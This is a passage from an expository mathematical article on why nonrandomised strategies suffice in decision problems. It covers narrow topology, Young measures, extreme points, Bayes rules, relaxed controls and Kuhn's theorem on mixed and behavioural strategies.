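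For the alternating rules, the graph of Gₙ has slope 1 where the rule's action is +1 and slope 0 where it is −1. These graphs approach the line G(x) = x/2, which has slope ½ everywhere.

Balder's proof for general actions and signals uses a theorem of Komlós. By that theorem, if the integrals of |φₙ| have a common bound, the functions φₙ have a subsequence whose running averages converge at almost every point, as do those of every further subsequence. Balder applies this to the expected values of countably many continuous functions of the action, chosen so that these values determine a distribution on A. A diagonal argument gives one subsequence that works for all of them. Along this subsequence, the running averages of the distributions δₙ(· | t) converge to a distribution at almost every signal t, and these limits form the limiting strategy.

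The alternating rules show why we need averages here. Except at the endpoints of the pieces, rₙ(t) is +1 if the nth binary digit of t is 0, and −1 if that digit is 1. For almost every t, both digits occur infinitely often, so the action never converges. But by the strong law of large numbers, the proportion of 0s among the first N digits tends to one half for almost every t, so the average of the first N point masses approaches the fair coin.

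Bauer's principle also requires a locally convex Hausdorff space. The narrow topology is locally convex because the tests that define it are linear in the strategy. It is Hausdorff once we identify strategies that agree at almost every signal, because the tests together distinguish any two strategies that differ on a set of positive probability. *Regularized Bayesian best response learning in finite games* (2021) checks these conditions for finitely many actions. A strategy is then a bounded function from signals to lists of probabilities, and compactness follows from a standard criterion for weak convergence of integrable functions.

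If a countable family of events generates all the measurable sets of signals, the set of behavioural strategies is compact whenever every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. Balder shows that, up to this identification, a distance then describes narrow convergence. For other signal spaces, he refers to a version of the theorem that does not use sequences.

### How much does the narrow topology add?

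If the signals form a complete separable metric space, Balder's topology is the same as Milgrom and Weber's on the set of strategies. This may be surprising, because weak convergence is defined using only functions that are continuous in the signal. The topologies would differ if the signal distribution were not fixed. For example, the point masses at 1/n converge weakly to the point mass at 0, but the probability that the signal is exactly 0 is 0 for every n and 1 in the limit.

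A fixed μ rules this out. For any event B and any ε > 0, there is a continuous function g of the signal, with values between 0 and 1, that differs from the indicator of B by less than ε on average under μ. Replacing the indicator with g in the test for B and c changes the result by at most ε times the largest value of |c|. This bound holds for every strategy because all strategies share the signal distribution μ. Therefore, if the joint distributions converge weakly, the test with B also converges.

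Milgrom and Weber's topology already allows a payoff that jumps as the signal varies, such as a tax bill that changes suddenly at an income threshold. Balder's approach removes the need for a metric on T, and Kojevnikov and Song describe his improvement on the earlier equilibrium theorem in the same way. Control theorists use a similar topology for joint distributions, Manfred Schäl's w-s topology. Its test functions are bounded, continuous in the action and only measurable in the other variable. *A Universal Dynamic Program and Refined Existence Results for Decentralized Stochastic Control* (2018) uses this topology, together with a fixed marginal, to obtain compactness.

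In the narrow topology, a set of strategies can also be compact when the action set is not. Balder's condition uses a function h(t, a) ≥ 0 for which the actions with h(t, a) ≤ m form a compact set at each signal t and for each number m. If the expected value of h has the same upper bound for every strategy in a sequence, some subsequence converges narrowly. Suppose that any real number is a possible action, but only strategies with an expected squared action of at most 100 are available, so the rule "always choose n" is available only up to n = 10. With h(t, a) = a², the condition holds and the bound of 100 carries over to the limit, so the available strategies form a compact set.

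### When is the expected payoff continuous?

Compactness is useful only if the objective is continuous in the same topology, or at least upper semicontinuous. The expected payoff is affine whenever it is finite, for the same reason as in the two-signal example. For continuity in the narrow topology, the following conditions are enough:

1. The payoff u(a, t) is measurable, and continuous in the action at each signal.
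2. Some function ū(t) with a finite integral under μ satisfies |u(a, t)| ≤ ū(t) for every action and signal.

To prove this when A is a compact metric space, we approximate u by a finite sum v of test functions. Each term of v is a continuous function of the action on one event and zero elsewhere. For any ε > 0, we can choose v so that

∫ maxₐ |u(a, t) − v(a, t)| μ(dt) < ε.

Such a sum exists because some countable set of continuous functions on A approximates every continuous function on A arbitrarily well, and because the integrable bound lets us make the contribution of the omitted signals as small as we like. Replacing u by v changes the expected payoff of every strategy by less than ε. By the definition of narrow convergence, the expected value of v along any narrowly convergent sequence converges to its value under the limiting strategy. The limit of the expected payoffs therefore differs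 from the payoff of the limiting strategy by at most 2ε. Since ε was arbitrary, the two are equal.

With finitely many actions, every function of the action is continuous, so the integrable bound is the only condition left to check. This bound allows unbounded payoffs. For example, if the signal t is uniform on (0,1], a payoff with |u(a, t)| ≤ 1/√t is acceptable, because the integral of 1/√t over (0,1] is 2.

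Without such a bound, continuity can fail even when the payoff is continuous in the action at every signal. Let the signal t be uniform on (0,1], and let the actions be 0 and the fractions 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The action 1/n has payoff n if t < 1/n and 0 otherwise, and the action 0 always has payoff 0. At any signal, the payoff from 1/n is 0 once n is large enough, so the payoff is continuous at the action 0. The rule "always choose 1/n" has expected payoff n · (1/n) = 1 for every n, but these rules converge to "always choose 0", which has expected payoff 0. The best payoff available at signal t is roughly 1/t, and its integral is infinite.

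If the payments in this example were losses, the expected payoff would jump up in the limit, from −1 to 0. This discontinuity can't prevent a maximum from existing. Upper semicontinuity excludes only drops in the limit, so it requires an integrable bound only on the gains.

The payoff may also jump in the action, as long as it takes the higher value at the jump. Kojevnikov and Song use an example in which people contribute to a public good and receive it only if total contributions reach a threshold. In a version with one contributor, let the good be worth 3 and the threshold be 1. A contribution of a gives a payoff of 3 − a if a ≥ 1, and −a otherwise. This payoff is upper semicontinuous, and the best contribution is 1, which gives a payoff of 2.

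For a payoff that is upper semicontinuous in the action and has an integrable bound, one proof approximates it from above by continuous functions. At each signal, let

uₖ(a, t) = max_b [u(b, t) − k·d(a, b)],

where d is the distance between actions. Each uₖ is continuous in a, and as k grows the functions decrease to u. (They also need to be measurable in the signal, which takes a technical argument.) The expected value of uₖ is continuous in the strategy, and the expected value of u is the infimum of these continuous functions over k. An infimum of continuous functions is always upper semicontinuous. Balder avoids the approximation by applying Fatou's lemma, an inequality between limits and integrals, to the running averages from the compactness proof.

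*Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* uses the corresponding condition for costs to be minimised. One of its existence theorems assumes that the set of joint distributions is compact under weak convergence and that the cost is lower semicontinuous in the actions and the random state of the world. The w-s topology requires only measurability in the random variables.

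If there are infinitely many actions, the test functions must be continuous in the action for the set of strategies to be compact, but they need only be measurable in the signal. Testing all bounded measurable functions of the action as well would make every bounded measurable payoff continuous in the strategy, but compactness would fail. On the action set [0,1], for instance, the rules "always choose 1/n" would have no convergent subsequence. Their only possible limit is "always choose 0", but the event "the action is 0" has probability zero under every rule in the sequence and probability one under that limit. Measurability is enough for the signal because the decision-maker can change the distribution of the action but not that of the signal.

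### Young measures and relaxed controls

A behavioural strategy with the narrow topology is also called a Young measure, after the mathematician L. C. Young. In 1937, Young introduced generalised curves for the calculus of variations, which seeks a curve or function that minimises an integral. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Young measure*, such a problem may have no solution among ordinary functions, even though a sequence of functions brings the integral ever closer to its greatest lower bound. A Young measure describes the limiting behaviour of the sequence.

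Balder's *Lectures on Young Measure Theory and its Applications in Economics* lists other names for the same object, including Markov kernel, randomised decision function and relaxed control. He describes Young measures as a kind of completion of ordinary functions, much as the real numbers fill the gaps between the rational numbers.

In control theory, the signal is often time. Suppose an object starts at position 0 and moves along a line for one unit of time, always with velocity −1 or +1. The cost is the integral of its squared position. If the velocity follows the alternating rule rₙ, the object zigzags between 0 and 1/2ⁿ, and the cost is 1/(3·4ⁿ), which approaches zero as the switching gets faster. No ordinary control has zero cost, because the object would have to stay at 0, but it is always moving.

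A relaxed control can give each velocity a weight of one half at every moment. The object then moves at the average velocity, 0, and the objective equals 0. Only relaxed controls attain this minimum. The objective is quadratic in the control, so the argument for affine objectives does not apply.

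## Are the extreme points exactly the nonrandomised strategies?

The corners of the square in the two-signal example are the four nonrandomised rules. More generally, the extreme points of the set of all behavioural strategies are exactly the nonrandomised strategies, for any distribution of signals and any compact metric space A of actions, as long as every behavioural strategy is available. As before, we treat two strategies as the same if they agree at almost every signal, so a strategy that randomises only on a set of signals with probability zero counts as nonrandomised.

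### Splitting a randomised strategy

Suppose that δ randomises on a set of signals that has positive probability. Then δ is not extreme, because it is the midpoint of two different strategies. To construct them, we choose a set B of actions and make B more likely in one strategy and less likely by the same amount in the other.

*One set B works for enough signals.* At different signals, δ may randomise over quite different actions, so a set that works at one signal may fail at another. But a countable list of candidates is enough. Some countable set of actions comes arbitrarily close to every action in A. Take the balls around these actions with radius 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Suppose that at some signal t each of these balls had probability 0 or 1. Countably many balls of radius 1/n cover A, so for every n at least one of them would have probability 1. The intersection of these balls, one for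 each n, would have probability 1 too, and it can contain only one action, so δ would not randomise at t. At every signal where δ does randomise, then, some ball on the list has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. Countably many events of probability zero cannot add up to an event of positive probability, so for at least one ball B the set

S = {t : 0 < δ(B | t) < 1}

has positive probability.

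*The shift.* Write b(t) for δ(B | t) and Bᶜ for the actions outside B. For every set C of actions, let

δ₊(C | t) = (2 − b(t)) δ(C ∩ B | t) + (1 − b(t)) δ(C ∩ Bᶜ | t),

δ₋(C | t) = b(t) δ(C ∩ B | t) + (1 + b(t)) δ(C ∩ Bᶜ | t).

None of the factors is negative, and the total probabilities are (2 − b)b + (1 − b)² = 1 and b² + (1 + b)(1 − b) = 1. Both formulas are measurable in t because b is, so δ₊ and δ₋ are behavioural strategies. The two factors on B average 1, and so do the two factors on Bᶜ, which makes δ the midpoint. The probability of B is 2b − b² under δ₊ and b² under δ₋. These numbers differ at every signal in S, so δ is not an extreme point. (The same split, into 2q − q² and q², showed earlier that an extreme selling rule q takes only the values 0 and 1.)

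For example, let the signal t be uniform on [0,1], and let δ draw the action uniformly from [0, t]. Let B be the set of actions below ½. If t is at most ½, B has probability 1 and the shift changes nothing. At t = 1, B has probability ½ under δ, ¾ under δ₊ and ¼ under δ₋.

*A nonrandomised rule has no such split.* Suppose that the rule f is the midpoint of two strategies δ′ and δ″. At almost every signal t,

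1 = ½ δ′({f(t)} | t) + ½ δ″({f(t)} | t).

Neither probability exceeds 1, so both equal 1. Both strategies therefore choose f(t) at almost every signal, so they are the same strategy.

The proof uses the metric on A only to find the countable list of balls, so A need not be compact. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, following Vivek Borkar, gives the result for standard Borel spaces, which include the real line. Roubíček (2021) credits the result for Young measures to Berliocchi and Lasry and to Castaing and Valadier in *Fine metrizable convex relaxations of parabolic optimal control problems*.

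The proof also doesn't assume that the signal distribution is atomless. The shift moves probability between actions at a fixed signal, so it works with one signal, two signals or a continuum. Atoms start to matter when the strategy must also satisfy a constraint. *Analysis of a toy model for optimal crop protection* (2024) proves a constrained version for functions on a region of space that take values between 0 and 1 and have a fixed integral. The extreme points again take only the values 0 and 1, but the measure there is volume, which has no atoms.

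### The main theorem

We can now combine this with compactness and Bauer's maximum principle. Assume that:

1. The signal has a known distribution μ, and a countable family of events generates the measurable sets of signals.
2. The set A of actions is a nonempty compact metric space.
3. The payoff u(a, t) is measurable and, at each signal, upper semicontinuous in the action.
4. Some function ū(t) with a finite integral under μ satisfies |u(a, t)| ≤ ū(t) for every action and signal.
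5. The decision-maker acts once, may use any behavioural strategy, and maximises expected payoff.

*Theorem.* Under these assumptions, some nonrandomised rule maximises expected payoff over all behavioural strategies.

*Proof.* The behavioural strategies form a compact convex set in the narrow topology, and expected payoff is affine and upper semicontinuous on this set. By Bauer's principle, some maximiser is an extreme point, and every extreme point is a nonrandomised rule.

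With finitely many signals and actions, the first four assumptions hold automatically.

If the signals form a continuum, nonrandomised rules come arbitrarily close to every strategy, because, as Roubíček notes, ordinary functions on a region of space are dense among the Young measures. They therefore come arbitrarily close to the maximum of any continuous objective, but they need not reach it. In the earlier control problem, the zigzags approach an objective value of 0 that no ordinary control attains. If the objective is affine, the theorem ensures that some nonrandomised rule reaches the maximum, because one of the maximisers is an extreme point.

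### Choosing a best action at each signal

There is a more direct proof. At each signal t, let m(t) be the highest payoff available and M(t) the set of actions that achieve it. Because A is compact and the payoff is upper semicontinuous in the action, M(t) is nonempty and closed. Choose an action f(t) from M(t) at every signal. For any behavioural strategy δ,

∫ u(a, t) δ(da | t) ≤ m(t) = u(f(t), t),

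because an average cannot exceed the largest value. Integrating over the signals gives U(δ) ≤ U(f), so f is optimal.

The function f must be measurable, but careless choices among tied actions can make it nonmeasurable. Suppose that the signal t is uniform on [0,1], the actions are −1 and +1, and the payoff from action a is a². Both actions are best at every signal. If we choose +1 on a nonmeasurable set of signals and −1 elsewhere, we choose a best action at every signal, but the probability of choosing +1 is undefined.

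When A is the interval [0,1] and the payoff u is continuous in the action, we can let f(t) be the largest best action for each t. Then f(t) ≥ c exactly when the maximum of u over [c,1] equals its maximum over [0,1]. By continuity, each maximum is the supremum over a countable set of actions, so it is measurable in t, and therefore f is measurable.

In general, we can use a selection theorem that Kuratowski and Ryll-Nardzewski published in 1965. It applies if each M(t) is a nonempty closed subset of a complete separable metric space and, for every open set G of actions, the signals at which M(t) contains a point of G form a measurable set. The proof builds f by successive approximation. We list a countable dense set of actions. At each signal, we start with the first action on the list within distance 1 of M(t). We then move to the first one within ½ of a point of M(t) near the previous choice,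 and keep halving the distance. At every stage, the rule takes countably many values, each on a measurable set of signals. The choices converge to a point f(t) of M(t), and f is measurable.

This proof also identifies all the optimal strategies. The inequality above is an equality at almost every signal if and only if δ puts all its probability on M(t) there. An optimal strategy may therefore randomise, but only among actions that tie for best.

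The selection argument requires that the choice at one signal not affect the payoffs or available actions at any other. It does not require a convex set of strategies or a notion of convergence between strategies. For example, suppose the signal t is normally distributed, the action a can be any real number, and the payoff is −(a − t)². The set of all behavioural strategies is not compact, but the rule f(t) = t is optimal.

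Some problems have no best action at some signals. Even then, every randomised strategy has a nonrandomised rule that does at least as well, provided that expected payoffs are finite. Suppose that the actions are real numbers. Instead of randomising after the signal, draw a number r uniformly from [0,1] beforehand, and let g(t, r) be the smallest action a for which δ gives actions up to a a total probability of at least r. For a fixed r, this is a nonrandomised rule, and

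U(δ) = ∫₀¹ U(g(·, r)) dr.

The average of these payoffs cannot exceed all of them, so for some r the rule g(·, r) has a payoff of at least U(δ). In the two-signal example, suppose the strategy chooses A with probability 0.8 at signal 1 and 0.4 at signal 2, and A is ordered before B. The rule is then AA for r up to 0.4, AB from there to 0.8, and BB above 0.8. The average payoff is 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1.9, the same as before, while AB has a payoff of 2.5. *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions* uses the same method for several decisions in sequence.

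### Bayes rules in statistics

A statistician observes data t whose distribution depends on an unknown parameter θ, then chooses an action a with loss L(θ, a). The risk of a decision rule at θ is its expected loss when θ is the true parameter. A Bayes rule minimises the average risk under a given prior distribution over θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule has risk at least as low at every θ and strictly lower at some θ.

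In *An extension of the usual model in statistical decision theory* (1980), Balder derived a general existence theorem for admissible, nonrandomised Bayes rules. The paper extends Abraham Wald's classical model of statistical decisions. It combines "geometric" functional analysis with the theory of multifunctions, which assign a set of points, such as M(t), to each signal.

A Bayes rule can be inadmissible if the prior ignores some parameter values. Suppose that a machine is either sound or defective, and that an inspector accepts or rejects it after a test. A sound machine never triggers an alarm, whereas a defective one does so with probability 0.9. The loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. If the prior gives probability 1 to "sound", then a Bayes rule must accept when there is no alarm, but it may do anything after an alarm. These are three of the Bayes rules:

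| After an alarm | Risk if sound | Risk if defective |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0 | 0.55 |
| Reject | 0 | 0.1 |

All three accept when there is no alarm, and only the last is admissible.

With finitely many parameter values, extreme points give a short proof that some Bayes rule is both admissible and nonrandomised. Let μ be the equally weighted average of the data distributions for the different values of θ. Each of these distributions then has a density p(t | θ) with respect to μ, and the risk at θ is

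R(θ, δ) = ∫ ∫ L(θ, a) p(t | θ) δ(da | t) μ(dt).

The Bayes risk is affine in δ. If the action set is compact and the loss is bounded and lower semicontinuous in the action, the Bayes rules form a closed face of the set of all behavioural strategies. By Bauer's principle, the sum of the risks over all θ attains its minimum on this face at an extreme point of the face. That point is also extreme in the whole set, so it is nonrandomised.

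It is also admissible. If another rule had a risk at least as low everywhere and lower somewhere, that rule would also be a Bayes rule, with a smaller sum of risks, which is impossible.

### Repeated decisions

In a Markov decision process, a system moves between states and the decision-maker chooses an action in each state it visits. The choice in one state can change how often the system visits the others. In an absorbing process, the system eventually reaches a set of states where it stays and there is no further payoff. For these problems, the useful convex set is the set of occupation measures, which give the expected number of periods spent with each combination of state and action. The expected total payoff is linear in the occupation measure.

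Averaging two occupation measures is not the same as averaging the two policies. Suppose there is one active state, in which "stop" ends the process at once and "continue" ends it with probability ½ each period. Always stopping gives one expected period of "stop", and always continuing gives two of "continue". The midpoint is half a period of "stop" and one of "continue". A policy with this occupation measure must stop with probability ⅓, since "stop" accounts for a third of the expected periods, whereas averaging the policies gives probability ½.

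Deterministic policies still correspond to extreme points. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) proves that if a policy with one fixed action for each state has a finite occupation measure, that measure is extreme. If the measure were an average of two others, the point mass on the fixed action in each state would be a weighted average of two policies' action distributions. A point mass is extreme among the distributions on actions, so both policies must choose that same action. Conversely, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *On the Feinberg-Piunovskiy Theorem and its extension to chattering policies*, cite earlier work showing that in an absorbing model without constraints every extreme occupation measure comes from a deterministic policy.

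### Optimal control without convexity

In optimal control, the signal is time, and each choice can affect the state at every later moment. Consider again an object that starts at 0 and moves for one unit of time with velocity −1 or +1. This time, we want to keep it far from its starting point, so the cost to be minimised is

J = −∫₀¹ y(t)² dt,

where y(t) is its position. Always moving right gives J = −1/3, and so does always moving left. These are the two best controls. Moving right for the first half and left for the second gives only J = −1/12, although at every moment the object has the velocity that one of the best controls prescribes. So we cannot treat each moment as a separate problem and select among its best velocities.

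The extreme-point proof still works. Under a relaxed control δ, the position is

y(t) = ∫₀ᵗ ∫ a δ(da | s) ds.

This is affine in δ, so J is concave. J is also continuous in the narrow topology, so Bauer's principle, applied to the convex function −J, gives a minimiser of J that is an extreme relaxed control, which is an ordinary control. If we reverse the sign of the cost, J becomes convex and the principle no longer applies. This is the earlier problem of keeping the object near 0, where only a relaxed control attains the minimum.

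Balder (1994), in *New Existence Results for Optimal Controls in the Absence of Convexity*, built existence theorems on this idea by applying a Bauer-type principle to the relaxed problem. The paper's subtitle is "The Importance of Extremality". As Coron, Deng and Zhang (2026), in *A Palais–Smale type condition for optimal control problems*, point out, one of its corollaries covers systems of the form

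y′(t) = B(t)y(t) + b(t, u(t)),

where the control u does not affect the matrix B. In such a system, the state is affine in the relaxed control, because the weights that carry earlier inputs forward depend only on B. This fails if the control multiplies the state. For example, let y′ = uy with y(0) = 1. The final state y(1) is 1 if u is always 0, and e² ≈ 7.39 if u is always 2. Giving each value a weight of one half at every moment leads to e ≈ 2.72, well below the average of 4.19.

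The more common existence proofs also begin with an optimal relaxed control, but use measurable selection to turn it into an ordinary one. In *Existence in optimal control problems of certain Fredholm integral equations*, for example, Roubicek and Schmidt (2001) choose, at each point, a single control value that has the same effect on the state as the relaxed control has on average, at no greater cost. To guarantee that such a value exists, they assume that the attainable combinations of effect and cost form a convex set, counting any higher cost for the same effect as attainable too. The moving object violates this assumption because no available velocity equals the average of −1 and +1. Selection needs convexity here, though not for a single decision, because the replacement must preserve the path of the state.

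Balder's approach replaces this convexity assumption with conditions on the whole cost function. In the calculus of variations, *On a classical problem of the calculus of variations without convexity assumptions* (Cellina and Colombo, 1990) similarly proves that a minimum exists if the part of the integrand that depends on position is concave in position. In *Existence results for optimal control problems with some special non-linear dependence*, Pedregal and Tiago (2014) note that concavity is hard to check when the cost contains products of state and control. They assume instead that, for each state and each attainable average velocity, only nonrandomised control values achieve the lowest cost. The two approaches cover different problems. For example, the object that should stay far from 0 has a concave cost but fails Pedregal and Tiago's condition, because only a randomised choice produces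 the average velocity 0.

Coron and colleagues prove existence for a system that Balder's corollary does not cover. The control takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the state has two components:

x₁′ = x₁ sin u + u and x₂′ = x₂ cos u + u².

Both states start at 0. The cost is the integral of M·t·u(t) over one unit of time, plus sin x₁(1) + cos x₂(1), where M is a constant above about 131. For a suitable sequence of controls whose costs approach the lowest possible value, the states converge along a subsequence. Because the first term of the cost is large, a single control value is best at almost every moment in the limit. The controls therefore also converge along a subsequence, in the distance that measures how long two controls differ. Their limit is an ordinary optimal control, whereas the alternating rules have no convergent subsequence in this distance.

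## When do mixed and behavioural strategies achieve the same outcomes?

A player using a mixed strategy draws a whole nonrandomised rule before play begins, whereas a player using a behavioural strategy draws an action at each decision. Two strategies of the same player are equivalent if they give every complete play the same probability, whatever the other players do, so they have the same expected payoff under any payoff function. In the two-signal example, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy and vice versa. The same holds for one decision with a continuum of signals, and for several decisions in sequence if the player forgets nothing.

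### One decision

*Two methods of randomization in statistics and the theory of games* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1951) dealt with a single decision. *A unified approach to several results involving integrals of multifunctions* (Balder, 1991) describes its result as follows: every Young measure amounts to a probability distribution over measurable functions. In other words, every behavioural strategy is equivalent to a lottery over nonrandomised rules.

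The lottery needs only one random number r, uniform on [0,1]. For actions on the real line, we have already used the rule that g(t, r) is the smallest action a for which δ((−∞, a] | t) ≥ r. For each signal t and each set C of actions, the probability that g(t, r) falls in C is then δ(C | t). If the actions form any other complete separable metric space, we can first label them with real numbers, using a map that is measurable in both directions, and then apply the same rule. Conversely, any jointly measurable g defines a behavioural strategy in which δ(C | t) is the probability that g(t, r) is in C.

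This lottery correlates the actions at different signals, because they all depend on the same r. With two signals, we could also draw the two actions independently. With a continuum of signals, independent draws are impossible. Suppose that t is uniform on [0,1], that g(t, r) is −1 or +1 with equal probability at each t, and that the actions at any two different signals are independent. For an interval B of signals, the expected square of the integral of g over B is

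E[(∫_B g(t, r) dt)²] = ∫_B ∫_B E[g(s, r) g(t, r)] ds dt = 0,

because the expectation on the right is 0 whenever s and t differ. So for almost every r, the integral of the rule g(·, r) is 0 over every interval with rational endpoints. The rule must then be 0 at almost every signal, but it only takes the values −1 and +1. A lottery over measurable rules therefore has to correlate the actions at different signals. As in the two-signal example, this does no harm.

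The construction also shows that every optimal behavioural strategy is equivalent to a lottery over optimal nonrandomised rules. An optimal δ puts all its probability on the set M(t) of best actions at almost every signal t, so for almost every r, g(t, r) belongs to M(t) at almost every signal. Balder gives a condition under which a Young measure is equivalent to a lottery over the integrable functions that select from a given family of sets.

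Kirschner (1976), in *On the risk-equivalence of two methods of randomization in statistics*, takes a different route, through Choquet's representation theorem. The paper shows, under fairly general conditions, that each mixed strategy of a statistician has a behavioural strategy with the same risk at every value of the unknown parameter θ, and vice versa. In the setting of the main theorem, the argument is short. The behavioural strategies form a compact, convex and metrizable set whose extreme points are the nonrandomised rules. By Choquet's theorem, each δ is the barycentre of a probability distribution Λ on these rules. If the loss is bounded, the risk is an expected payoff with the sign reversed, so it obeys the barycentre formula:

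R(θ, δ) = ∫ R(θ, f) Λ(df).

The same Λ works for every θ because it depends only on δ. Conversely, every lottery Λ over rules has a barycentre, which is the equivalent behavioural strategy.

This argument treats strategies as the same if they agree at μ-almost every signal, so it needs one distribution μ that gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under some θ. No such μ exists if, for example, θ can be any number in [0,1] and the data reveal it exactly. The construction with a uniform random number still works then, because it reproduces δ at every signal.

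### Information sets and perfect recall

When a player makes several decisions, we need to describe what the player knows at each one. A game tree has a point for every situation that can arise during play. An information set is a set of points where the same player moves and that the player cannot tell apart. Information sets now replace signals, and a nonrandomised strategy, or plan, assigns one move to each of the player's information sets.

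A player has perfect recall if all the points in any one information set have the same history of that player's own information sets and moves. Harold Kuhn introduced the condition in 1953. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Characterizations of Perfect Recall*, quote his explanation that the rules allow each player to remember "everything he knew at previous moves and all of his choices". Under Kuhn's formal definition, any plan that allows play to reach one point of an information set must allow play to reach every other point of that set. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that this definition and two later ones are equivalent, even in games with infinitely many stages or a continuum of actions.

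They also give a new characterisation of perfect recall. If a choice is treated as the set of plays that remain possible after it, perfect recall holds exactly when any two choices of the same player are disjoint or nested. The player's own choices therefore branch like a tree, even if other players and chance move in between.

### Kuhn's theorem

*Theorem.* In a finite game, every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy.

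*From mixed to behavioural.* For a sequence σ of the player's own moves, let W(σ) be the total probability of the plans that prescribe every move in σ. For the empty sequence, W = 1. By perfect recall, the same sequence σ(h) of own moves leads to every point of an information set h. For each move a at h, let

δ(a | h) = W(σ(h)a) / W(σ(h)),

where σ(h)a is the sequence σ(h) followed by a. This is the conditional probability that the plan prescribes a at h, given that it prescribes the moves leading to h. If W(σ(h)) = 0, the player never reaches h, and we can choose δ(· | h) as we like.

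Take a play on which the player makes the moves a₁, a₂, …, aₖ. Under δ, the probability of making all these moves when called upon is

W(a₁) · W(a₁a₂)/W(a₁) · … · W(a₁…aₖ)/W(a₁…aₖ₋₁) = W(a₁…aₖ).

This is also their probability under the mixed strategy. (If one of the numerators is 0, both probabilities are 0.) Chance and the other players contribute the same factors, so the play has the same probability under both strategies.

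*From behavioural to mixed.* Before play, the player draws a move for each information set independently, using the probabilities in δ. Under perfect recall, no play passes through the same information set twice, so the player never uses the same draw twice.

For example, the earlier lottery selects the plan (A, G) with probability 0.6 and (B, H) with probability 0.4. Suppose the player chooses between A and B first. If the player remembers the first move, the second choice has two information sets, one after A and one after B. The formula then gives a behavioural strategy that chooses A with probability 0.6, and always chooses G after A and H after B. If the player forgets the first move, the second choice has only one information set, and no behavioural strategy reproduces the lottery. Foo and Schipper (2025) state the theorem in both directions, so that a game has perfect recall if and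 only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy.

### Infinite games

In an infinite game, a mixed strategy is hard even to define. If a player observes a signal t in [0,1] and then chooses an action in [0,1], the player's plans are the measurable functions f from [0,1] to itself. To define a lottery over these plans, we must decide which sets of plans count as events. The action f(t) must also be jointly measurable in f and t, or the expected payoff may be undefined. Robert Aumann showed in 1961 that no choice of events makes f(t) jointly measurable on the set of all Borel measurable plans.

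Allowing only lotteries over countable lists of plans would avoid the problem but exclude useful strategies. Lhomme and colleagues give the example of a player who picks a positive number x while an opponent tries to guess it. If the guess is y, the player's loss is 1/√|x − y|, or 0 if y = x. A lottery over a countable list gives some number a positive probability, so the opponent can make the expected loss as large as they like by guessing close enough to that number. If the player instead draws x from the density e⁻ˣ, the expected loss is at most 2√π ≈ 3.54 for every guess.

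Aumann solved this in *Mixed and Behavior Strategies in Infinite Extensive Games* (1964) by describing the random draw instead of a distribution over plans. A mixed strategy is then a measurable function of the player's information and a random outcome drawn before play, like g(t, r) for a single decision. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, use a version in which the player has independent uniform random numbers, one for each decision. In a mixed strategy, each action may depend on all of these numbers. In a behavioural strategy, it may depend only on the number for that decision, and in a nonrandomised strategy on none of them.

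With these definitions, Kuhn's theorem extends to continuous actions. The ratio in the proof no longer works if every sequence of moves has probability zero, so Heymann and colleagues replace it with a conditional distribution. This requires the spaces of actions and information to be Borel spaces, such as the real line. Aumann's theorem allows countably many decisions in an order fixed in advance. Heymann and colleagues let the order depend on what happens during play, but allow only finitely many decisions.

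### When a payoff contains products

Kuhn's theorem does not by itself make the payoff affine in the behavioural probabilities. Suppose that a player first stops or continues, and after continuing goes left or right. The payoff is 1 for stopping, 3 for going left and 0 for going right. If the player continues with probability p and then goes left with probability q, the expected payoff is

U(p, q) = (1 − p) + 3pq.

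The strategies still fill the unit square, and its corners are nonrandomised, but U is not affine because it contains the product pq. The corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) have payoffs 1 and 3, which average 2, but the payoff at their midpoint (½, ½) is 1.25. The corners (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same midpoint, but their payoffs are 0 and 1, which average ½, so the midpoint payoff is above their average. U is therefore neither convex nor concave, and Bauer's principle does not apply to it on the square.

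We can still reach a corner by changing one probability at a time, because U is affine in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p. From (½, ½), raising q to 1 increases the payoff to 2, and then raising p to 1 increases it to 3. However, the midpoint between two strategies in the square no longer corresponds to a fair coin toss between them. A fair coin toss between "stop" and "continue, then go left" has an expected payoff of 2. A player who reaches the second decision under this lottery must have drawn the second plan and always goes left, so the equivalent behavioural strategy is (½, 1), not (½, ½).

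### The sequence form

The remedy is to describe a strategy by the probabilities of sequences of moves. As von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, explains, we replace each product of behavioural probabilities with a single new variable. Write S for stop, C for continue, L for left and R for right. The new variables are

x(S) = 1 − p, x(C) = p, x(CL) = pq and x(CR) = p(1 − q).

They must be nonnegative and satisfy two equations:

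x(S) + x(C) = 1 and x(CL) + x(CR) = x(C).

The probability of reaching a decision must equal the sum of the probabilities of reaching it and then making each available move. The expected payoff is now x(S) + 3x(CL), which is linear in x. We recover the behavioural strategy by division, as in Kuhn's proof. For example, q = x(CL)/x(C) if x(C) is positive.

The two equations together give x(S) + x(CL) + x(CR) = 1, so the possible strategies form a triangle. Its vertices are:

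| x(S) | x(C) | x(CL) | x(CR) | Plan | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stop | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Continue, then go left | 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Continue, then go right | 0 |

All three vertices of the triangle correspond to nonrandomised strategies. The triangle has one fewer vertex than the square because the whole edge p = 0 becomes a single point. A player who always stops never reaches the second decision, so q makes no difference.

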